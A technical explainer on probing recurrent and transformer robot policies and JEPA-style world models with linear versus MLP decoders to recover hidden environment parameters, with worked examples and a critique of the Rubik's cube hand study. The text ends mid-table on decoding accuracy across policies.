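# Linear and nonlinear decoders for reading environment parameters from neural network policies

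## Randomized environments, policies with memory, and decoders

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that picks an agent's next action based on what the agent has observed. For robots, it is now usually a neural network trained in a physics simulator, where it can practice extensively and falls do no damage. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so researchers often use domain randomization. They train the policy across many simulated worlds whose masses, frictions and other physical constants vary at random, hoping that the real world will resemble one more variation.

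A policy with some form of memory may infer the constants of its environment and retain them as it acts. Good behavior doesn't show that it does, because a successful policy may only have exploited correlations present in its training, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SleepWalking*, a study of legged robots that walk without cameras. Researchers therefore freeze the network, record its activations, and train a second model, a decoder (often called a probe), to predict the hidden constant from those activations. How much a good prediction proves depends greatly on the kind of decoder.

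### Environments with a hidden parameter

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each episode, their simulator drew new values for 95 quantities. The puck's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kg, its friction setting from 0.1 to 5, and the mass of each arm link from a quarter of its default to four times its default. Most of these values stayed fixed for the episode, but the delay between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step. The policy's input contained positions and velocities but none of the physical constants. OpenAI later used the same method for a robot hand.

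An environment parameter, written θ, is a property of this kind: fixed for the episode and absent from the policy's input. Training looks for the policy π with the highest total reward on average over the draws of θ:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\right]$$

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gave the setting its standard form. Its examples are an agent that swings bats of different weights and one that handles cups with different amounts of liquid. Tasks in a family share the same states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition function, $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$, where θ is drawn from a prior $P(\theta)$ when the task begins.

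Given θ, the current state is all that a policy needs. Without θ the past matters as well, because every transition is evidence about it. Bayes' rule gives the belief after t steps:

$$b_t(\theta) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i<t} T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta)$$

The policy's action probabilities do not appear in this formula because the policy chose its actions without access to θ. Since θ is constant during the episode, old evidence remains valid. An ideal agent could act on the current state and $b_t$ alone. A neural network policy has to learn any substitute for $b_t$ that it uses, and the reward doesn't specify the form of that substitute.

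### What a policy gains from memory

Suppose an arm must strike a puck so that it slides half a meter, and the friction coefficient $\theta$ is either 0.1 or 0.4. A puck that leaves the arm at speed $v$ slides a distance $d = v^2/(2\theta g)$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. The right speed is therefore about 1 m/s on the slippery table and about 2 m/s on the rough one. The policy's input is the same for both tables before the strike, so a deterministic policy without memory must use one speed for both. At 1.4 m/s, the puck slides a full meter on the slippery table and 25 cm on the rough one. A policy with memory can first tap the puck lightly, observe how far it slides, and then choose the right speed.

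Real tasks are often easier than this for memoryless policies, because the current observation shows part of what went wrong. If the puck stops short, the arm can push it again. This is probably one reason the memoryless policy of Peng and colleagues did fairly well in simulation, with a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.91 for a policy with memory. On the real arm, the rates were 0.67 and 0.89, though over only 12 and 28 trials.

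Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, measured more directly how much the compromise reduces performance by including a policy that received θ as an extra input. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with eight randomized parameters, that policy earned an average reward of 1474, while a memoryless policy trained on the same range of environments earned 1025. In a second task, where an arm strikes an object toward a goal, the object stopped 0.13 m from the goal when the policy received θ and 0.30 m away when it did not. A recurrent policy has memory, so it could infer θ, but it may not learn to do so in training. Zhou and colleagues write that their recurrent policy beat the memoryless one, but in their table of test results it did worse in both tasks, earning 917 on Hopper and leaving the object 0.42 m from the goal.

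Theory also supports giving policies memory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the best policy that domain randomization could produce with the best policy for the true environment. It assumes a finite set of candidate environments, in each of which an agent can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time. If the policy has memory, its total shortfall in reward over an episode of $H$ steps grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{H}$, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. The worst-case shortfall for policies without memory grows in proportion to $H$.

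If the candidate environments are clearly distinguishable, the bound is tighter still. The proof uses an explicit strategy that goes to the states where the candidates behave differently, rules out the wrong ones, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. It shows only that the best randomized policy can't score much worse than this strategy, not that trained policies follow it. Chen and colleagues say they do not know what the best randomized policy does.

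Not every θ is worth inferring. In the cart-pole task, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length and noted that the best policy is still to move the cart left when the pole falls left. A policy therefore doesn't need to estimate the pole's mass to do well. When a decoder fails to find a parameter, the reason may be that inferring it wouldn't improve performance on the task.

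### What recurrent and transformer policies keep from the past

A policy's memory state is the set of activations that carry information from earlier time steps. Which activations these are depends on the architecture.

A recurrent network updates a fixed-size memory at every step. The most common kind in this literature is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries two vectors forward: a cell state c and a hidden state h. When a new input arrives, the network combines it with the previous hidden state to compute a candidate update g and three sets of gates, f, i and o, each a number between 0 and 1 for every unit. The rest is short:

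$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the updated cell state appears in the hidden state. The cell state therefore accumulates information over time.

The difference matters for decoding because the later layers (those between the decoded activations and the action) normally receive only h. In the puck-pushing policy of Peng and colleagues, 128 LSTM units take in the current state and the previous action, and their output joins a separate branch that carries the current state and the goal. Two more layers then lead to the action. If an output gate is near zero, a decoder trained on the cell state can pick up a quantity that those two layers do not receive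 at that step. Reading the cell state is still a normal choice. For instance, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports decoders on the cell state of a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

A transformer keeps a sequence of tokens that encode past observations and actions, rather than a running summary of them. At every layer, the network computes an activation vector for each token and stores two projections of it, a key and a value. When a new observation arrives, the attention mechanism compares the new token with the stored keys and adds a weighted average of the stored values to the new token's activations. The network's weights don't change while it acts, so any adjustment to a new task has to come from the forward pass over the context (*Beyond Linear Attention*, 2026).

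Information about θ can therefore be spread over the stored activations of many past tokens, each holding a small piece of evidence, or attention may already have gathered it into the newest token, where later layers can use it. A decoder usually reads one token at one layer, and its result can depend on which layer is chosen. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear decoders recovered hidden goals from a frozen six-layer transformer, but only from activations deep in the network.

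### A decoding study, step by step

The following basic study tests whether the memory state of a trained puck-pushing policy with 128 LSTM units encodes the friction.

1. Freeze the policy, so that nothing in the later steps can alter it.
2. Run it in, say, 1,000 environments with newly drawn parameters. At a chosen time step, save the memory state m together with the true θ from the simulator's settings.
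3. Set 300 of those environments aside.
4. Fit a decoder on the other 700. A linear decoder predicts $\hat\theta = w \cdot m + b$, which here means 128 weights and a constant. Ridge regression, a frequent choice, also penalizes large weights. A nonlinear decoder puts at least one hidden layer in between and is usually a small multilayer perceptron (MLP).
5. Compare the predictions with the true values in the 300 held-out environments.

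Step 3 is easy to get wrong because θ is the same at every step of an episode and memory states a few steps apart are nearly identical. If a researcher pools all time steps and splits them at random, a flexible decoder can match each test point to its neighbors from the same episode and copy their label. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, avoided this by splitting the data 70/30 by episode. The hidden variable there changes within the episode, but the danger is similar. Splitting by episode isn't enough when episodes share parameter values. Zhou and colleagues trained their policy for the striking task on a grid of only 25 environments, so two different episodes could easily have the same θ. They tested the policy on values between the grid points, and a decoder for such a policy needs to be tested the same way. Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based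 Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, fitted decoders to a walking robot's LSTM with 40,000 training points and 10,000 test points, but do not state whether the two sets came from different environments.

The score depends on the type of prediction. If the researcher sorts friction into low, medium and high, the natural score is accuracy, the fraction of test cases that the decoder classifies correctly. A decoder that gets 240 of 300 cases right has an accuracy of 0.80. That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. If half the environments have medium friction, a decoder that ignores the activations and always outputs "medium" gets 0.50. Allchin rescales accuracy so that this baseline becomes 0 and perfect prediction becomes 1, which would turn 0.80 into 0.60.

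For a continuous parameter the usual score is R², which compares the decoder's squared error with that of always predicting the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\theta - \hat\theta)^2}{\sum(\theta - \bar\theta)^2}$$

For four pucks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 kg, the denominator in R² is 0.05. If every prediction is off by 0.05 kg, the numerator is 0.01 and R² is 0.8. On held-out data, R² can be negative if the decoder does worse than predicting the mean.

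Cross-entropy scores a classifier by the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the true class. The penalty is 0.32 bits when $p$ is 0.8, 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when the classifier makes a confident mistake and $p$ is 0.01. Two decoders with equal accuracy can therefore have very different cross-entropies.

All three numbers depend on both the activations and the decoder. *PhyLatent* (2026) gives an example from world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change rather than choose actions. Using the same activations from one frozen model, a ridge decoder predicted physical state with an R² of 0.27 when it had 1% of the training data and 0.74 when it had all of it.

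### The dispute over decoder strength

Suppose that after the tap on the puck, the memory state holds two numbers, the speed v of the tap and the distance d that the puck slid. The friction coefficient is then $v^2/(2gd)$. This is not a weighted sum of v and d, so a linear decoder will predict it poorly unless v and d vary little. A researcher who used only a linear decoder might wrongly report that the memory has no information about friction, even though v and d determine the coefficient. An MLP with enough data will learn the formula and predict friction almost perfectly, but its score doesn't show that the policy ever computed the coefficient, because the MLP does the division itself.

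So a weak decoder can miss information in the policy's features, and a strong one can compute something the policy never does. Researchers disagree about which error is worse, and hence about which decoder to trust. Neither result alone shows what the policy itself can read from its features. In the puck example, the later layers are also nonlinear, so they might compute the same ratio from v and d, or they might choose the next push from v and d without forming a friction estimate. Even if a linear decoder had succeeded, the later layers might give no weight to the direction it found. Allchin uses "recovers the state" to mean that a linear decoder can recover it from the policy's features, "and nothing more".

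## What linear and nonlinear decoders can recover

Linear and nonlinear decoders differ in the functions they can fit. Their scores depend on that difference and on the exact quantity they must predict. Below, h is the vector of activations a decoder receives, from whichever layer, and m is mass.

### What each decoder can fit

For a continuous parameter, ridge regression fits the linear decoder $\hat\theta = w \cdot h + b$ by minimizing

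$$\sum_i (\theta_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The solution has a closed form, so the fit can't fail because someone stopped training too early. For classes, logistic regression gives each class k its own weights and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

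An MLP with one hidden layer predicts

$$\hat\theta = v \cdot \phi(Wh + c) + b$$

where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, fitted both types to vectors of 192 activations and gave the MLP 256 hidden units. (A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is trained to predict the activations that the next observation will produce, rather than its pixels.) For a single target, that MLP has 49,665 adjustable numbers and the linear decoder has 193.

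The activations can be treated as points in a space with one axis per unit. A linear decoder's prediction rises steadily along one direction, w, and stays constant at right angles to it, so the points that share a prediction form flat, parallel sheets. Logistic regression has the same limitation, because its boundary between any two classes is also flat. If the policy's activations move along a curve as θ changes, the best direction captures only part of the change.

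Each ReLU unit in an MLP outputs zero on one side of a flat sheet and rises steadily on the other. By adding up many such folds, the MLP can follow a curve or mark off a closed region. It can multiply too, because

$$uv = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2\right]$$

and each square depends on a single weighted sum, so a handful of folds can approximate it. With enough hidden units an MLP can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, ratios included as long as the denominator stays away from zero. Whether training finds that function from a limited sample is a separate matter.

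Neither decoder's score measures how large a signal is. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the variables of interest occupy activations with arbitrarily small variance, and a linear decoder still recovers them exactly by using large weights. The ridge penalty discourages large weights, so it can lower the score for a small signal. Suppose one activation equals 0.01θ, where θ has variance 1, and the decoder has 700 training examples. With λ = 1, the fitted prediction shrinks to about 6.5% of the true θ, for an R² of 0.13, although the activation determines θ completely. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the R² is practically 1. Zhu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, while *PhyLatent* used 1. Rescaling every activation to unit variance before fitting removes most of the problem, and a study that doesn't do this should at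 least report λ.

### Three masses and three choices of unit

In an example without noise, a block has a mass m of 1, 2 or 4, each equally likely, and a force u gives it the acceleration a = u/m. A policy that has pushed the block once can compute a/u, which is 1/m. In this example, the policy stores 1/m in its memory state and nothing else about the mass.

A linear decoder of 1/m then gets an R² of 1.00. But a researcher is more likely to decode the mass itself, or perhaps its logarithm, because those are natural ways to record a simulator's settings. The best straight-line fits from the stored number give the following predictions.

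| Mass m | Stored 1/m | log₂ m | Prediction of log₂ m | Prediction of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.86 | 3.57 |

For log₂ m, the squared errors add up to 0.071 and the squared deviations from the mean to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.071/2 = 0.96. For m, the sums are 0.643 and 4.667, so R² is 0.86. An MLP would get 1.00 in all three cases, because it only has to pass a curve through three points.

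The memory is the same throughout, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.86 comes entirely from the unit of the target. The drop grows as the range of masses widens. The puck masses of Peng and colleagues spanned a factor of four, like the masses here, but their arm link masses spanned a factor of sixteen. For masses of 1, 4 and 16, the linear R² from a stored 1/m is 0.89 for the logarithm and 0.62 for the mass. A researcher who sees 0.62 next to an MLP's 1.00 might wrongly conclude that the policy had done less than half of the inference, when it had fully inferred the mass and stored it as 1/m.

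It is therefore sensible to try a few forms of the parameter that the physics suggests, such as m, 1/m and log m, and to report the results for all of them. Trying dozens and reporting only the best would restore some of the flexibility that the linear decoder was meant to exclude.

### Storing an estimate or storing the evidence

The policy could also postpone the division. Suppose it keeps two running sums over its pushes:

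$$A = \sum_t u_t a_t, \qquad B = \sum_t u_t^2$$

Since $a_t = u_t/m$, the ratio A/B equals 1/m. A and B are evidence statistics, which together determine the parameter, but neither is an estimate of it. A depends on both the mass and how hard the policy has pushed, and B doesn't depend on the mass.

Let B be 1 (one push of force 1) or 4 (four such pushes) with equal probability, independently of m. How well can a linear decoder predict 1/m from A and B?

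The mean of 1/m is 7/12. Write d for the deviation from it, d = 1/m − 7/12. A linear decoder can form the combination

$$A - \tfrac{7}{12}B = B\left(\tfrac{1}{m} - \tfrac{7}{12}\right) = Bd$$

and predict 7/12 + kBd for some constant k. The error is then d(1 − kB). Adding a further multiple of B, or another constant, only increases the squared error, because d averages zero for each value of B. As B and m are independent, the mean squared error is the variance of 1/m multiplied by the average of (1 − kB)². The best k is E[B]/E[B²], and substituting it gives

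$$R^2 = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[B])^2}{\mathbb{E}[B^2]}$$

With B equal to 1 or 4, E[B] is 2.5 and E[B²] is 8.5, so R² = 6.25/8.5 = 0.74. If B is 1 or 16 instead, R² = 72.25/128.5 = 0.56. The masses have dropped out of the formula, and only the spread of B matters. The six cases for B equal to 1 or 4 show where the linear decoder goes wrong:

| m | B | A | True 1/m | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
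| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

A linear decoder makes the same prediction for a block of mass 2 after much pushing as for a block of mass 4 after little pushing. On a plot of A against B, points with the same mass m lie on a ray from the origin with slope 1/m. The decoder's predictions are constant along parallel lines, which can't match rays with different slopes.

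There are reasons why a network might keep such sums. If each measured acceleration contains Gaussian noise of variance s², the log-likelihood of a mass m is

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\left(\frac{A}{m} - \frac{B}{2m^2}\right)$$

plus terms that don't depend on m. So A and B contain everything that the pushes reveal about the mass. B also shows how much evidence there is, which a bare estimate of 1/m does not. Updating them means adding one number to each sum after every push, and an LSTM cell state with a forget gate near 1 can do this easily once the network has computed ua and u².

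If an MLP succeeds where a linear decoder fails, that doesn't show that the policy stores evidence rather than a finished estimate. As the examples above show, a policy that stores a finished estimate of 1/m also produces this gap if the researcher decodes m. The absence of a gap doesn't show that the policy stores a finished estimate, either. If the policy always pushes equally hard, B is the same in every episode, so the formula gives R² = 1 and a linear decoder recovers 1/m perfectly from A alone, even though the policy stores evidence. This could easily happen when decoding at a fixed early time step, when all episodes contain about the same amount of pushing.

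Two other checks are more informative. A researcher can fit decoders that predict A and B directly. They can also hold the mass fixed, vary the amount of pushing and see whether the linear prediction of 1/m changes. In the table it changes from 0.71 to 1.07 for the lightest block, whereas a memory holding only the finished estimate would give the same prediction both times. The second check is weaker with noisy observations, because a sensible estimate also stays near the prior average until there is enough evidence. A policy may also hold both the sums and their ratio, in which case linear decoders succeed for all three.

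### Classes, angles and posterior means

A linear decoder can do better when the parameter is sorted into classes. With the same memory, which holds A and B, a linear classifier can choose among the three masses by giving each mass m the score A/m − B/(2m²). For a given m, this is a weighted sum of A and B. The correct mass gets the highest score in all six cases, so the accuracy is 1.00, whereas the linear regression had an R² of 0.74. The classifier can do this without division because it only has to check whether A exceeds 0.75B, which separates mass 1 from mass 2, and whether A exceeds 0.375B, which separates mass 2 from mass 4.

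Grouping values into classes can also make the task harder for a linear decoder. Suppose the memory stores 1/m for masses of 1, 2 and 4, and a two-class linear decoder must detect whether the mass is 2. Its output can only rise or only fall as 1/m increases, so it can't output yes at 0.5 and no at both 0.25 and 1. Its best accuracy is 2/3, the same as always predicting no. With a separate class for each mass, a linear decoder would make no mistakes.

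*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When Nanda and colleagues used linear decoders to predict whether a disc was black or white, accuracy reached only 62–75%. It rose to 99% when the decoders predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's color depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move, and on whose turn it is. If both are coded as +1 or −1, the color is their product, which a linear decoder can't compute. The first result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the network kept no simple record of the board.

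The survey also lists networks whose activations trace out circles, for example when representing days of the week. Angles often cause similar trouble in robotics. If a memory stores an object's orientation φ as the pair (cos φ, sin φ), a linear decoder can read the sine and cosine perfectly. But if the target is φ in radians, between −π and π, and every orientation is equally likely, the best linear fit uses only the sine and has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. Even an MLP has difficulty near the jump from π to −π, where almost identical activations have labels nearly 2π apart. Symmetric objects need another adjustment. A rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so in some experiments Zhu and colleagues used the sine and cosine of 2θ as targets, where θ is the rectangle's angle.

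So far the observations have been free of noise. With noise, the true θ may be the wrong target, because even an ideal observer wouldn't know it. Let θ have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each observation be θ plus noise of variance 4. The posterior mean, which is the best guess after n observations with average $\bar y$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n] = \frac{n\bar y}{n+4}$$

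and the highest R² that any decoder can expect for θ is n/(n + 4). That is 0.2 after one observation and 0.8 after sixteen. A policy that stored the posterior mean exactly would thus look poor early in the episode if the decoder's target were θ. With the posterior mean as the target, the R² would be 1.00 at every step. Decoding both separates two questions: how much the past reveals about the parameter, and how much of that the policy has retained.

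The second target requires computing the posterior, which is simple for Gaussian noise but hard for a simulator with contacts and 95 randomized quantities. Approximating the posterior adds errors to the labels. The choice of unit also still matters. If masses 1 and 4 are equally probable, the mean of m is 2.5, but the mean of 1/m is 0.625, which corresponds to a mass of 1.6. For a policy that stores A and B, the posterior mean of 1/m is generally also a ratio, so the linear decoder again cannot recover it exactly.

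### Paired scores from world models

Several papers from 2026 report both decoders on the same activations, but for world models used in control, not for policies. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains an encoder that turns each camera image into 192 numbers and a predictor that forecasts the next 192 from the current ones and an action. A planner chooses actions by searching for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoding of a goal image, so no layers map the activations to an action. The decoded quantities are positions and angles that are mostly visible in the camera image, whereas a network would have to infer an environment parameter from past observations. The scores are therefore useful for comparing the decoders, but they are not evidence that policies infer hidden parameters.

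The gap between linear and nonlinear decoders is smallest in Two-Room, a task in which a point moves between two rooms joined by a door. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reimplemented LeWorldModel and decoded the point's position from 4,000 frames, using 80% to fit the decoders and the rest to test them. The R² was 0.9977 for ridge regression and 0.9994 for a two-layer MLP. Position is evidently close to a linear function of the model's activations, although the result comes from a single training seed.

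Singh also found that these scores depend on how the decoder is fitted. In his training logs, where decoders had far fewer examples, one version of the model scored between 0.992 and 0.997 and another between 0.931 and 0.953. When he refitted decoders for both versions on the same 4,000 frames, after correcting a normalization fault in the models, the scores differed by 0.0006. He attributes the earlier difference to the ridge penalty, which dominates when there are few examples for 192 activations. More data also narrowed the gap in *PhyLatent*, whose model led LeWorldModel by 0.34 in R² with 1% of the decoder's training data and by 0.13 with all of it.

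The gap between linear and nonlinear decoders is larger for angles. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, and three of the papers decode the block's angle. The table gives mean squared errors. The reported correlations suggest that the targets have a variance of about 1, so R² is roughly one minus the error.

| Model | Reported by | Linear error | MLP error |
|---|---|---|---|
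| PLDM, an earlier world model | Maes and colleagues | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| LeWorldModel | Maes and colleagues | 0.187 | 0.021 |
| LeWorldModel | Zhao and colleagues | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Sub-JEPA | Zhao and colleagues | 0.218 | 0.021 |
| LeWorldModel | Zhu and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| LeWorldModel with auxiliary head | Zhu and colleagues | 0.052 | 0.006 |

LeWorldModel's training pushes the whole activation vector toward a Gaussian distribution. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead applies this constraint to many small random projections of the vector. For the block's angle, the linear score got worse while the MLP score got slightly better, though the MLP improvement disappears if one uses the 0.021 that Maes and colleagues report for LeWorldModel. The results still support the idea that a change in training can make a quantity harder to read linearly without making it harder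 for an MLP to recover. Average planning success in Push-T rose from 85% to 89%, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points across seeds, so the worse linear score didn't come with clearly worse control.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that rotation is inherently nonlinear and that the projections break up its structure. The first explanation would also apply to LeWorldModel, so only the second could account for the difference between the two models. Decoders for the sine and cosine of the angle would show how much of the gap is due to the choice of target, but the paper doesn't report them.

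Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Push-T. During training, they added an auxiliary head, a small network that had to recover the objects' outlines from the activations. The linear decoder's error for the angle fell from 0.088 to 0.052, while the MLP's error rose slightly, from 0.005 to 0.006. They write that in Two-Room the linear score got worse and the MLP score improved, but in their table both errors fell, the linear error from 0.0038 to 0.0026 and the MLP error from 0.00018 to 0.00012.

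An MLP can score worse than a linear decoder, even though it can represent every function that a linear decoder can. When Zhu and colleagues decoded the rotation of a cube from LeWorldModel's activations, the linear decoder had an error of 1.01, about the same as always predicting the mean. The MLP's error was 1.16, presumably because it had fitted chance patterns in its 50,000 training examples that didn't recur in the test set. An MLP's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, and when a linear decoder matches or beats an MLP, the reason may only be that the MLP had too little data or regularization.

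## Decoding physical parameters from recurrent robot policies

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 looked for hidden environment parameters in the memory of recurrent robot policies, rather than in world models. One used a robot hand that turns a cube, and the other used a two-legged walking robot.

### Behavioral evidence from a robot hand

OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to rotate a block in its palm to a target orientation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) explains that the policy was an LSTM because memory should let it adapt to its environment. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) added the Rubik's cube as a second task and tested whether policies adapt in this way.

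The policy has a layer of 2,048 units followed by an LSTM with 1,024 units. For the block task, the policy receives noisy measurements of the fingertip positions and the block's position and orientation, plus the goal.

Automatic domain randomization (ADR), the method used to train the policy, starts with a single simulated environment, so every parameter's range has zero width. ADR repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and measures the policy's performance. It then moves that edge outward if the policy does well enough, or back in if the policy does badly. The ranges therefore widen as the policy improves.

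Before fitting any decoders, Akkaya and colleagues looked for adaptation in the policy's behavior. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the Rubik's cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4 seconds. These averages include only trials in which the hand completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in hard environments would have dropped out of the later averages, and even a policy that never adapted would have seemed to speed up.

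When they erased the memory state after the tenth flip, the next flips were slower again, though not as slow as the first. They attribute the difference to the cube already lying in a good position. In another test, they kept the memory but resampled all the physical parameters mid-trial. This also slowed the policy, and it made failures more likely than erasing the memory did, presumably because the policy acted on what it had inferred about the old environment.

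So the policy uses its memory to handle the cube better. But the test can't identify which parameters the policy had inferred, because erasing the memory removes everything in it, including anything the policy tracks about its current movement. The decoders were meant to identify the inferred parameters.

### Decoding size, mass, gravity and time step

Akkaya and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each parameter to predict whether it was above or below an average value. Each decoder took as input z = h + c, the sum of the LSTM's hidden and cell states, and had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and a sigmoid output. They used memory states from steps 1, 30, 60 and 120 of an episode (0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds) and tested the decoders in held-out environments.

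Accuracy was close to chance at the first step, then rose to over 80% for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the accuracies reflect how much each parameter matters for the task, since a larger cube makes it harder to rotate a face than a heavier cube does. They also found that mass was easier to decode in the block task than in the Rubik's cube task. They hypothesize that the block policy needs to know the mass because it tosses the block, whereas the Rubik's cube policy turns the cube more deliberately.

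These explanations are plausible, but size may also be easier to infer than mass. When two fingertips touch opposite sides of a cube, the distance between them is close to its size, and the policy receives the fingertip positions as input. Mass affects only how the cube moves. The paper doesn't report a test of this explanation, but one could train a separate network to predict each parameter from the full history of observations. If that network also predicted mass poorly, the observations would probably contain too little information about mass, whether or not the policy needed it.

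The choice of labels makes the mass result even harder to interpret. Akkaya and colleagues write that they drew each parameter uniformly from its range, but the "average" that separates the two classes is not always the midpoint of that range. If the sampling was uniform, always guessing the more common class would give the following accuracies.

| Parameter | Block: range (threshold) | Constant guess | Rubik's cube: range (threshold) | Constant guess |
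|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, mm | 46–64 (55) | 50% | 49–66 (57) | 53% |
| Time step, s | 0.05–0.15 (0.10) | 50% | 0.05–0.13 (0.09) | 50% |
| Gravity, m/s² | 6–14 (9.8) | 53% | 6–14 (9.8) | 53% |
| Mass, g | 23–179 (78) | 65% | 36–158 (90.2) | 56% |

For the block's mass, the constant guess beats the reported 50–60% accuracy. A trained decoder should at least match a constant guess, so perhaps the sampling was not uniform in mass, or the classes were closer to balanced for some other reason. The paper doesn't give the share of each class. Without it, the mass results don't show that either policy stores the mass, and they are weak evidence for the idea about tossing. The size result is much more reliable because the constant guess gets at most 53%.

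### Adding the hidden state to the cell state

Using h + c as the input is an unusual choice. Each vector has 1,024 entries, and their sum also has 1,024, so it discards information. By the LSTM's equation for h, each entry of the sum is

$$z_i = c_i + o_i \tanh(c_i)$$

If a cell holds 1 and its output gate is closed, h is 0 and z is 1. If the cell holds 0.6 and the gate is at 0.745, h is 0.40 and z is again 1. The decoder can't distinguish these two cases, although later layers receive 0 in the first and 0.40 in the second. With over a thousand units, others may carry the missing information, so little may be lost in practice.

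The sum causes a bigger problem when decoding succeeds. Entries of h lie between −1 and 1, but entries of the cell state c can be much larger. If a cell holds 5, for example, h adds at most 1. A high accuracy might therefore come almost entirely from c, even though the later layers receive only h. Fitting separate decoders to h and c would have shown which of them the cube's size could be decoded from, and a third decoder given both vectors side by side would have avoided the information loss caused by adding them.

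Akkaya and colleagues don't report a linear decoder or a decoder for an untrained network. Their MLP has 65,665 trainable parameters, and they don't state how many environments they used to train it. The policy may therefore have stored an estimate of the cube's size, or it may have stored evidence statistics from which the MLP computed the size.

### The entropy curve for cube size

For the cube's size, Akkaya and colleagues also trained a decoder that divides the range into eight equal bins, each about 2 mm wide. They treated its output probabilities $p_k$ as an approximation to the policy's belief about the size and calculated the entropy

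$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

which is 3 bits if all eight bins are equally likely. In test environments, the entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and then leveled off at about 2 bits. That is the entropy of a belief spread evenly over four of the eight bins, or about 8 to 9 mm. The drop takes about as long as the first flip, which fits the behavioral results. Akkaya and colleagues take the plateau as evidence that their policies "only store the amount of information they need to act optimally".

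That conclusion is difficult to draw from this curve, because entropy measures how confident the decoder is, not whether it is right. A decoder that gives probability 1 to the wrong bin has an entropy of 0. Entropy is meaningful if the decoder is well calibrated, so that bins with a predicted probability of 0.25 are correct a quarter of the time, but the paper doesn't report calibration. Reporting the cross-entropy on the same environments would have helped, because it penalizes confident mistakes.

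Akkaya and colleagues also trained the eight-bin decoder only on memory states from 4.8 seconds into the episode, then applied it to other times. If the policy encodes size differently at 9 seconds, the decoder may miss information that is still there, and the curve could flatten after about five seconds even if the policy kept refining its estimate. The two-class decoders seem to avoid this problem, because the paper describes collecting their training data separately for each time step. The plateau could also come from noise in the observations, information lost by adding h and c, or the limits of a small decoder. None of these explanations depends on what the policy needs to act optimally.

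### Accuracy across four policies

Akkaya and colleagues expected policies trained with more randomization to store more about their environments. To test this, they decoded the cube's size from four block policies, always at 4.8 seconds. The successes in the table are the average number of consecutive goals each policy reached in simulation, out of a maximum of 50.

| Policy | Days of training | ADR entropy | Successes | Decoding accuracy |
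|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 | −0.881 | 21.0 | 0.68 ± 0.021 |
| Medium | 4.37 | −0.135 | 34.4 | 0.75 ± 0.027 |
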